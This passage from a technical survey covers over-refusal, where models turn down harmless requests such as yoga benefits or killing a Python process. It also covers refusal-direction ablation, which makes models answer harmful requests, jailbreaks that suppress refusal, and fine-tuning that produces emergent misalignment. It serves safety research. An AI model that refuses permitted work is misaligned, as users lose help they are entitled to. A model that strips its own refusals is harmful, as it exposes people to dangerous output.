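| Organisms | 75–90% | 12–65% |
| Locations | 70–77% | 55–65% |
| Research topics | 53–69% | 12–19% |

Research topics are the hierarchy most like the chemistry ladder, and steering rarely worked on them. Qwen3 14B shows the same gap between detection and steering for organisms, where the vectors identified 80% of parents but steering changed only 12%. A direction that detects a category well can be nearly useless for control. In such cases a designer would do better to use the direction to decide when to trigger some other response.

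A narrow edit can also affect the broader categories above it. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues edited only a place's immediate parent, for example by moving Tokyo from Japan to France. When the new parent was on another continent, the model switched to the matching region in 56% of cases and to the matching continent in 63%. When the new parent shared the old region and continent, as China does with Japan, the model kept each in 85% of cases. The edited model's answers therefore tended to be consistent with the hierarchy, but far from reliably.

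### Feature splitting

A designer can also look for the rungs among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The SAE rebuilds an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and its size affects how broad each latent is.

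Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. A latent for mathematics, for example, may split into one for algebra and another for geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. An SAE with about 16,000 latents had separate latents for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lower-case l, instead of one latent for both.

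Splitting makes broad interventions harder, though it doesn't destroy information. A designer who wants to suppress toxic chemistry may have to find separate latents for pesticides, industrial poisons and nerve agents, and each one she overlooks is a source of leakage. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain the narrow category she wants. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts.

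A single latent can represent a narrow category when it activates strongly and a broader one when it activates weakly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a latent in a news classifier that activates most strongly on nuclear weapons. At lower strengths, it seems to activate on troop deployments, threats and general politics. A designer who labels this latent from its top examples would consider it narrow, but removing it wherever it activates would affect a lot of ordinary news.

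### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent represents them instead. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to keep few latents active. In their toy model, a broad feature is present in 25% of inputs and a narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. An SAE with one latent for each feature would have an average of 0.30 of these latents active per input. If the narrow latent represents both features and the broad latent switches off whenever the narrow one fires, the average falls to 0.25 with equally good reconstruction. The trained SAE learned the second arrangement.

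Applied to chemistry, let $c$ be the direction for chemistry in general and $n$ the direction for what is special to nerve agents, with both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. A text about ordinary chemistry has the activation $c$, and a text about nerve agents has $c + n$. After absorption, the chemistry latent still has the direction $c$, while the nerve agent latent has the direction $c + n$. Suppressing the chemistry latent means subtracting its contribution, $f_{\text{chem}}(x)\,c$, from each activation:

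| Text | Activation | Chemistry latent | Nerve agent latent | Activation after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemistry | $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nerve agents | $c + n$ | 0 | 1 | $c + n$ |

The intervention removes the whole activation on ordinary chemistry. The chemistry latent does not activate on nerve agents, so the intervention leaves the activation there unchanged. A measure meant to block all chemistry would therefore hinder a student balancing equations and fail to block a request about nerve agents. The designer might not notice, because every example that activates the latent is about chemistry.

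In this toy case, she could avoid the gap by removing the direction $c$ from every activation, whether or not the latent fires. This would leave only $n$ in the activation for the nerve agent text and nothing in the activation for the ordinary chemistry text. Suppressing the nerve agent latent instead would remove both $c$ and $n$, but only from texts on which that latent fires.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. One Gemma Scope latent appears to detect words that start with S, but on the word "short", a separate latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to give the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if its "starts with S" component had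 already been removed.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Changing the sparsity mostly traded missed cases for false positives, or the reverse. SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while SAEs with many active latents tended to have the opposite problem. In a safety measure, missed cases would show up as leakage and false positives as over-refusal. No SAE matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. First letters are far simpler than weapons chemistry, but every word has an objectively correct answer, which makes missed cases easy to count.

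### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues designed an SAE that keeps broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. They named it after Russian nesting dolls. The SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first using only a small group of latents and then using progressively larger groups that contain the smaller ones. Apart from an auxiliary term, the training loss is

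$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the group sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Absorption increases the reconstruction error of the small groups. Suppose the smallest group contains the chemistry latent but not the nerve agent latent. If the chemistry latent does not activate on a nerve agent text, the group reconstructs neither $c$ nor $n$, an error of 2. If it does activate, the group misses only $n$, an error of 1. Training therefore favours keeping the chemistry latent active, and the nerve agent latent can specialise in $n$.

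Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with a standard type of SAE, with an average of 40 active latents per token in both:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. In another test, the researchers removed the latents for one class and checked whether a classifier lost accuracy only on that class. The Matryoshka SAEs isolated classes better than the six other designs. This result is closer to what a safety measure needs than the first-letter result, though none of the classes was a hazardous topic.

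Nested training doesn't let a designer choose the categories at each level. The early latents tend to capture whatever is broad and frequent in the training text, which may not match a category such as chemical weapons. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that useful features may not recur from one training run to the next, or at different levels of sparsity. A developer who retrains the sparse autoencoder may have to find and test all the relevant latents again.

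### Latents as topic detectors

SAE features can work well for recognising topics. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small classifiers to label each token of a model's response with one of seven topics, including law, finance and healthcare. The classifiers used 150 SAE features from each of ten layers in Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Although trained on finished conversations written by another model, they also worked on text as the Gemma models generated it. Inserting off-topic asides, removing topics or reordering sections lowered their scores by at most 5 points out of 100.

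Classifiers trained on the raw activations did equally well only when they were several times larger, so the SAE's main benefit here was a smaller monitor. Also, none of the seven topics is a subcategory of another, and telling healthcare from finance is probably much easier than telling nerve agents from pesticides.

Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are good inputs for safety classifiers. Mallagundla and Patel cite work by Smith and colleagues in which SAE-based probes did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar data. They also cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE features beat raw activations on safety classification, and a deployment at Rakuten in which SAE probes detected personal data better than other probes did. Some guidance for practitioners recommends against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance. Developers generally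 know which hazardous topics they want to block, so a linear probe trained on labelled examples is a sensible baseline for any SAE-based monitor.

### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model supplies examples rather than choosing a direction or a latent. Training changes the model to fit those examples, and the change can be much broader than the examples themselves. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training finds this general solution when a narrow one, giving bad advice only about medicine, would also fit the data.

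Training can find the narrow solution if it gets extra guidance. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the same project, describes how the team added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda D$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the harmful medical answers. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on that shift. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general non-medical questions normally. The method worked for steering vectors and for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

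Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model, and stability is how well the solution keeps its low loss when researchers perturb it. The general solution did better on both. A reader of the update suggested that this is because the narrow solution needs an internal test of whether a question is medical, and the loss rises sharply whenever that test misfires. This is only a conjecture, but a narrow rule does contain a condition that a general one lacks.

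Other work suggests that the general solution is hard to avoid. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo and colleagues had earlier found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject. None improved broad alignment without raising the training loss.

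These results are only indirect evidence about topic-level safety. A model may represent misalignment, which is a tendency to behave badly across many subjects, differently from a single subject such as nerve agents. The experiments also didn't measure whether training a model to refuse nerve agent questions makes it refuse pesticide questions. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues studied something closer to a safety measure. They trained models to stop refusing in specific domains, including cybersecurity, and found that this could also cause misalignment in other domains. A developer who retrains a model to be less strict in one field should therefore test it in others.

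The penalty that Soligo and colleagues used resembles the retain set in unlearning, and a developer could use it in the same way when teaching a model to refuse a narrow topic. It directly constrains the model only on the texts used to calculate $D$. To keep the model from refusing the pesticide chemist, the developer would need to include questions like hers in those texts, since general conversation might have little effect on how the model separates pesticides from nerve agents.

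## Refusal as one direction or many

Whether a developer can change a model's refusals about nerve agents without also changing its refusals about pesticides depends on how the model represents refusal. If one internal signal controls every refusal, any change to it affects all topics, but a narrower change may be possible if there are several signals.

### One direction for many harms

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the subtraction of average activations described earlier, known as difference of means:

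$$r = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{should refuse}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{should answer}]$$

Adding $r$ to the activations pushes the model towards refusal, and ablating it does the opposite:

$$\text{addition: } x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for refusal and one for chemistry, so that $\hat r = (1,0)$. A harmful chemistry request has the activation $(3,4)$ and a harmless one has $(0,4)$. Ablation changes the harmful request's activation to $(0,4)$ and leaves the harmless one's unchanged, so the model answers both. Adding $3\hat r$ to the harmless request's activation changes it to $(3,4)$, so the model refuses.

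*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single direction controlled refusal across many types of harm in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

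This result suggests that models represent refusal very broadly. The direction covered requests such as writing a defamatory article, which fall outside even the broadest category on the chemistry ladder. A developer who added this direction to stop a model from helping with nerve agents would also make it refuse questions about yoga.

The experiment could not rule out narrower directions, however. Arditi and colleagues averaged over a mixture of harmful requests, which cancels out much of what is specific to any one topic. This would produce a broad direction even if the model also had a separate one for each kind of harm.

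### Several independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for further directions with gradient descent, which improves a candidate direction in small steps. They optimised each direction so that adding it would cause refusals and ablating it would stop them without changing answers to harmless requests. To keep those answers unchanged, they used the same kind of penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to keep bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects.

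The search found entire cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few orthogonal vectors $b_i$ with non-negative weights:

$$\Big\{ \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. In the Qwen family, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in small models.

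Orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged in the same layer, but later layers mix the parts of an activation non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other later in the model. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must not change how present the other is in any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further, which suggests they act through different mechanisms.

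These mechanisms don't necessarily correspond to different topics. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction on the same kind of mixed data and towards the same target responses, so each one controls refusal in general, and a designer couldn't use any of them to target refusals about nerve agents alone.

The choice of direction affects the side effects. On the XSTest benchmark, adding the optimised direction made models refuse more harmful prompts at any given over-refusal rate than adding the difference-of-means direction did. Ablating the optimised direction also reduced accuracy less on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 before any change, 51.4 after ablation of the optimised direction, and 47.8 after ablation of the difference-of-means direction.

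### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal direction could represent the harmfulness of a request, the model's decision to refuse it, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models have a separate direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the request harmful.

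The two directions also appear at different points in the text. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues extracted the harmfulness direction from the text of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the text just after it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

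The opposite mismatch causes over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model may internally classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may therefore have misclassified the question as harmful, or it may have classified the question correctly and refused anyway. In the second case, a developer could reduce over-refusal by tying the decision to refuse more closely to the model's classification.

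Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of 12 open models to find two vectors. The answer vector $v_a$ separates requests the model answers from those it refuses, and the benign vector $v_b$ separates harmless requests from harmful ones. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal in all 12 models. They conclude that a request's position along $v_a$ carries no information about whether it is harmful, so strengthening or weakening $v_a$ only trades over-refusal for answering harmful requests, or the reverse.

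That conclusion doesn't follow from the angle. The points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are plotted on perpendicular axes, but each coordinate determines the other. Safety-trained models also refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so the position along $v_a$ must carry some information about harm. The trade-off has a simpler explanation that applies at any angle, which is that adding the same vector to every activation shifts harmful and harmless requests by the same amount.

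The method itself changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$ so that the position along the answer vector follows the position along the benign vector:

$$x W' v_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}\, x W v_b$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and the standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ put the two positions on the same scale. The method did 11.45% better than the best competing steering method on a combined score for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, and the models kept 95.92% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The original models had handled the test requests wrongly, so the benefit on everyday traffic would probably be smaller. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that also couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability.

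Neither method by itself narrows the target. With LLM-VA, a model refuses any request that falls on the harmful side of $v_b$. If the examples used to find $v_b$ put all toxic chemistry on that side, the model still refuses to answer the pesticide chemist.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance. For each kind, they used 32 prompts that a model should decline or tends to refuse wrongly, and 32 harmless ones.

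In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. The directions for kinds that involve harm were much closer to each other, with cosines mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, and the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92. The directions for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13.

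Joad and colleagues then added each direction to three models and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They designed the test so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each group. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
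| Safety concerns (a second dataset) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 93 / 98 |
| Help with crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Inappropriate topics | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 97 / 99 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Unsupported tasks | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
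| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |

Almost every direction raised both refusal and over-refusal, even directions unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. A developer who added the hate speech direction to block hate speech would get a model that refuses nearly everything.

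The results are so similar partly because the steering was strong enough to push most rates close to 100%. According to an appendix to the paper, the directions differ at moderate strengths. In one test, Llama refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones without steering. Gentler steering with the crime direction raised these rates by 16 and 5 percentage points, while the incomplete-requests direction raised them by only 2 and 4. These figures are imprecise because each group had 100 prompts, but they suggest that the choice of direction can improve the trade-off, as Wollschläger and colleagues also found.

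The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the general safety direction, they all cited harm or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama, which still cited safety most often after they added the first direction.

The directions may share an effect because they are different mixtures of largely the same features, with a smaller number of features for particular styles or subjects. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to list, for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, the 1,000 latents that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. In each of the three layers they checked, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists.

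Ablation was more selective than addition. After a safety direction was removed, Gemma refused at most 15% of the prompts in each harm-related set but 34–45% in the four sets for capability limits and unclear requests. Llama and Qwen showed a similar pattern with more exceptions. For example, Llama refused 43% of one safety set and only 11% of the incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues had selected these prompts because Gemma originally refused them, so the figures for the other two models are not true before-and-after comparisons.

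Small changes in the source prompts can also determine whether ablation works. In another test on Gemma, ablating the general safety direction from the table turned only 1.8% of refusals into answers, while ablating a direction built from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset turned 75.8% into answers. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model has a separate mechanism, because the researchers may have estimated the direction badly.

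These directions seem to depend more on the reason for refusing than on the topic. Each of the 11 sets covered many subjects, including politics and law. Joad and colleagues rewrote the safety prompts to keep the subject but invite a refusal based on the model's abilities. Adding the direction from the rewritten prompts raised refusals citing ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewriting experiments had no such effect, so the separation between topic and reason is incomplete. Still, a direction built from refused questions about nerve agents would probably represent harm in general much more than nerve agents.

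### Removing one kind of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested selectivity in the same Gemma model using requests for harmful content and questions about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions. The directions for the two kinds of request had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Khindkar and Povarova then switched off the SAE latents most associated with each kind and measured how often the model still refused.

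| Latents switched off | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content latents | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference latents | 95% | 35% |

The model answered all the ordinary questions throughout. The 55% represents 11 refusals out of only 20 harmful prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. The result also depends on how refusals are counted. The table uses a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. Under a language model judge, formal refusals of harmful requests fell only to 70%, and another 5% of the replies avoided the question. Formal refusals of self-reference requests fell from 65% to 40%, but most of the lost refusals became polite evasions, and the model disclosed little more than before.

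At first these results seem to conflict with the single control knob. Most of the conflict disappears once addition and ablation are considered separately. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of a harm signal and a self-reference signal reaches 1:

| Request | Signals (harm, self-reference) | No change | Add 1 to the harm signal | Remove the harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | (1, 0) | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
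| Show hidden instructions | (0, 1) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Benefits of yoga | (0, 0) | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

Adding either signal makes this model refuse everything, as in the steering table from Joad and colleagues. Removing one signal affects only the refusals that depend on it, as both papers found with ablation. The papers also agree that the choice of direction affects the style of refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction to self-reference requests, the model usually still refused, but it used more words and phrases about danger and illegality, up from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

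The papers differ on how much the two kinds of refusal share. In the toy model, separate signals feed a common refusal step, which fits the shared latents Joad and colleagues found. Khindkar and Povarova favour two distinct circuits, because ablation affects the two kinds of refusal at different depths in the model. But near the end of the model, switching off the harmful-content latents also weakened self-reference refusals, as it would if the two circuits met there. Khindkar and Povarova checked only three layers with about 20 prompts of each kind, which is too little to settle the question.

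Neither paper tested whether ablation can separate one hazardous subject from another. In the work by Joad and colleagues, the directions for two kinds of harm were far closer together than those for harmful content and self-reference, so two kinds of harm are harder to separate. Removing refusals about pesticides would therefore probably weaken refusals about nerve agents too.

### Removing false refusals

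Ablation can also reduce over-refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for a vector that causes only false refusals. They subtracted a model's average activation on ordinary harmless requests from its average on harmless requests that sound dangerous and that it tends to refuse. The resulting vector $w$ overlapped with the true refusal direction $\hat r$, so they removed the overlap before ablating it:

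$$w' = w - (w \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The table shows how often Llama 2 7B complied with each kind of request.

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | Harmless, hard OR-Bench | Harmless, hard XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| $w$ | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| $w'$ | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Ablating $w$ eliminated nearly all the false refusals but also made the model comply with almost half of the harmful requests. Ablating $w'$ removed more than half of the false refusals with almost no increase in leakage. Across five models, it raised compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts by 13 to 51 percentage points. Compliance with harmful requests rose by less than four points on each of two test sets, and general ability barely changed. The improvement was smaller on prompts from other sources. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, Llama 2 7B's compliance rose only from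 59% to 65%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 96% to 95%.

Developers can make the model more permissive by removing only part of the overlap. When a user asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused after full removal. After partial removal it replied but warned that this could harm the health of the fish, and when even less was removed it gave plain instructions. Compliance with harmful requests also rose as less of the overlap was removed, slowly in Llama 2 13B and faster in three other models. The amount removed therefore controls the trade-off between over-refusal and leakage, and the trade-off is better in models that separate false refusals from true ones well.

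The fish question shows that this method least helps people whose harmless requests share the most with harmful ones. Fully removing the overlap protects every shared feature, which in this case was violence. A programmer's question about killing a Python process shares little with a harmful request except the word "kill". The pesticide chemist's questions share real chemistry with harmful requests, so she would probably see less improvement. Wang and colleagues didn't test technical questions of this kind separately.

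### Refusal in written reasoning

All the models above answer directly, but reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, which can carry part of the refusal signal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered its activations away from refusal and varied how they handled its chain of thought.

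| Activations | Written reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Original text kept | 39% |
| Steered | Removed | 70% |
| Steered | Written again under steering | 94% |
| Not steered | Text written earlier under steering | 48% |

Removing the original reasoning made the model comply more often, so that reasoning had been counteracting the steering. The new reasoning also reversed almost half of the refusals without steering. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the reasoning text, and an intervention on one can fail because the other restores the refusal.

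The same could happen when a developer tries to reduce over-refusal. If a model reasons that the pesticide chemist's question is dangerous, it might still refuse to answer after the developer ablates a false-refusal vector. Reasoning could also make refusals more precise, because a model can write down the difference between a pesticide and a nerve agent even if its refusal direction doesn't separate them. Yang and colleagues tested only one model on a general set of harmful requests, so their results don't show whether this happens.

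## Steering by harm category

The directions for refusing different kinds of harm lie so close together that a developer can't make an intervention narrow just by picking one direction. Researchers have tried to address this by computing a separate steering vector for each category of harm, or by keeping one broad refusal vector and applying it only to requests in the target category.

### One vector for each kind of harm

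Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, computed a steering vector for each harm category. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) developed the method into SafeSteer in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*. SafeSteer is meant to produce harmless answers that stay on the subject, and to avoid refusing where possible. They suggest using it for a character in a crime-themed video game, who has to talk about crime and can't keep refusing the player.

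To build the vector for category $c$, the researchers run unsafe texts from that category and safe texts through the model. They record the activations $a$ from each layer's attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and average them over each text. The steering vector $\omega_c$ is the usual difference of means, the average for safe texts minus the average for unsafe texts.

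In an optional step to remove noise, the researchers pair each unsafe text with a safe one, compute the difference for each pair, and discard the half of the pairs with the smallest differences. The texts in a pair are often about the same topic, so a small difference may mean that the model hasn't separated the harm from the topic. While the model runs, the researchers add $m\,\omega_c$ to the same layer at every token, where $m$ sets the strength.

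Both papers use CatQA, which has 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories, and BeaverTails, which has about 330,000 exchanges labelled with 14 categories of harm. The researchers tested three categories from each. For CatQA, GPT-4 wrote a harmless question on the same topic as each harmful one. The researchers also tried replacing these harmless questions with general safe texts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The BeaverTails vectors used only general safe texts.

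The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe, without pruning. The figures in brackets are changes in coherence, which a separate model scored on a scale of roughly 0 to 4.

| Model and category | Unsteered | Same-topic safe texts | General safe texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | |
| Adult content (CatQA) | 70% | 60% (−0.03) | 60% (−0.06) |
| Hate, harassment and violence (CatQA) | 80% | 65% (−0.10) | 0% (−0.32) |
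| Physical harm (CatQA) | 80% | 55% (−0.10) | 0% (−0.37) |
| Child abuse (BeaverTails) | 80% | – | 58% (−0.19) |
| Terrorism and organised crime (BeaverTails) | 83% | – | 48% (−0.22) |
| Hate speech (BeaverTails) | 57% | – | 32% (−0.14) |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | |
| Adult content (CatQA) | 88% | 0% (−1.01) | 0% (+0.82) |
| Hate, harassment and violence (CatQA) | 93% | 0% (−1.10) | 0% (−0.22) |
| Physical harm (CatQA) | 80% | 0% (−0.97) | 0% (−0.46) |
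| Child abuse (BeaverTails) | 80% | – | 1% (−0.49) |
| Terrorism and organised crime (BeaverTails) | 85% | – | 3% (−0.54) |
| Hate speech (BeaverTails) | 61% | – | 3% (−0.32) |

These results are best cases, because the researchers tried several layers and reported the one that worked best for each category. Pruning reduced unsafe answers further in all three CatQA categories on both models, often without making the text worse.

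Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried sorting the activations by whether the model's own answer was safe or unsafe. On BeaverTails, Llama 3 8B then gave slightly more unsafe answers, 3% to 7%, but its text was much more helpful. In the terrorism category, helpfulness was 0.48 without steering, 0.60 with the simpler vector, and 1.79 with this method.

### Why general safe texts did better

In all six CatQA comparisons, vectors built with general safe texts reduced unsafe answers at least as much as vectors built with safe texts on the same topic. This seems to count against narrow steering, but only the safe texts were general, and the unsafe texts still came from a single category. Neither paper compares these vectors with one built from all kinds of harm together, so the results don't show whether separate category vectors are needed.

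A simple model suggests why general texts might work better. Suppose the activation on a harmful text is the sum of a common part $g$, a topic part $t$ and a harm part $h$. A safe text on the same topic has the activation $g + t$, and a general safe text has only $g$. The two steering vectors are then

$$(g + t) - (g + t + h) = -h \qquad\text{and}\qquad g - (g + t + h) = -t - h$$

A vector built from general safe texts pushes the model away from the whole topic as well as from the harm. This effectively stops harmful answers, but it makes the intervention broader. For toxic chemistry, it would also push the model away from the pesticide chemist's subject. The main experiments in both papers used harmful prompts, which can't reveal this effect on harmless requests. They also didn't test whether the vector for one category changed answers about another.

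Steering may also have lowered the unsafe rate partly by making the model incoherent. Ghosh and colleagues print four answers that Llama 2 7B gave when steered with general safe texts, and three are strings of repeated words such as "the" and "and". A judge looking for harmful content has no reason to mark gibberish as unsafe. The one readable answer was about adult content, the category in which the unsafe rate fell only to 60%.

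SafeSteer did better when the researchers took the vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat, a version of the model with extensive safety training. In one example, a user asks whether it would be funny to replace a mother's blood pressure medication with candy. The unsteered Llama 2 7B agreed completely. With the chat model's vector, it replied that this would probably not work out well because the mother might notice. This reply is on topic and less harmful, but it doesn't mention the medical danger.

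When the researchers steered the chat model itself, between 2.0% and 7.3% of its answers were unsafe in the three BeaverTails categories, and its helpfulness stayed within 0.3 points of the unsteered model's. But the paper lists the safety results under a multiplier of −0.5 and the quality results under 0.5, so the two sets of results may not come from the same steered model. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

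### A gate in front of a broad vector

In the SafeSteer experiments, the researchers already knew which category each prompt belonged to. A deployed system has to work this out for itself. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to test what a request is about and another to produce the refusal. The condition vector $c$ represents the target category, and the behaviour vector $v$ represents refusal in general. The rule is

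$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h), \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose $c = (1,0)$ and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5. A request with activation $(3,4)$ has projection $(3,0)$ and a similarity of 0.6, so the gate opens and the model refuses. A request with activation $(1,7)$ has a similarity of 0.14, so the gate stays closed and the model answers as usual. In some layers, the test works better in reverse, with the gate opening when the similarity is below the threshold.

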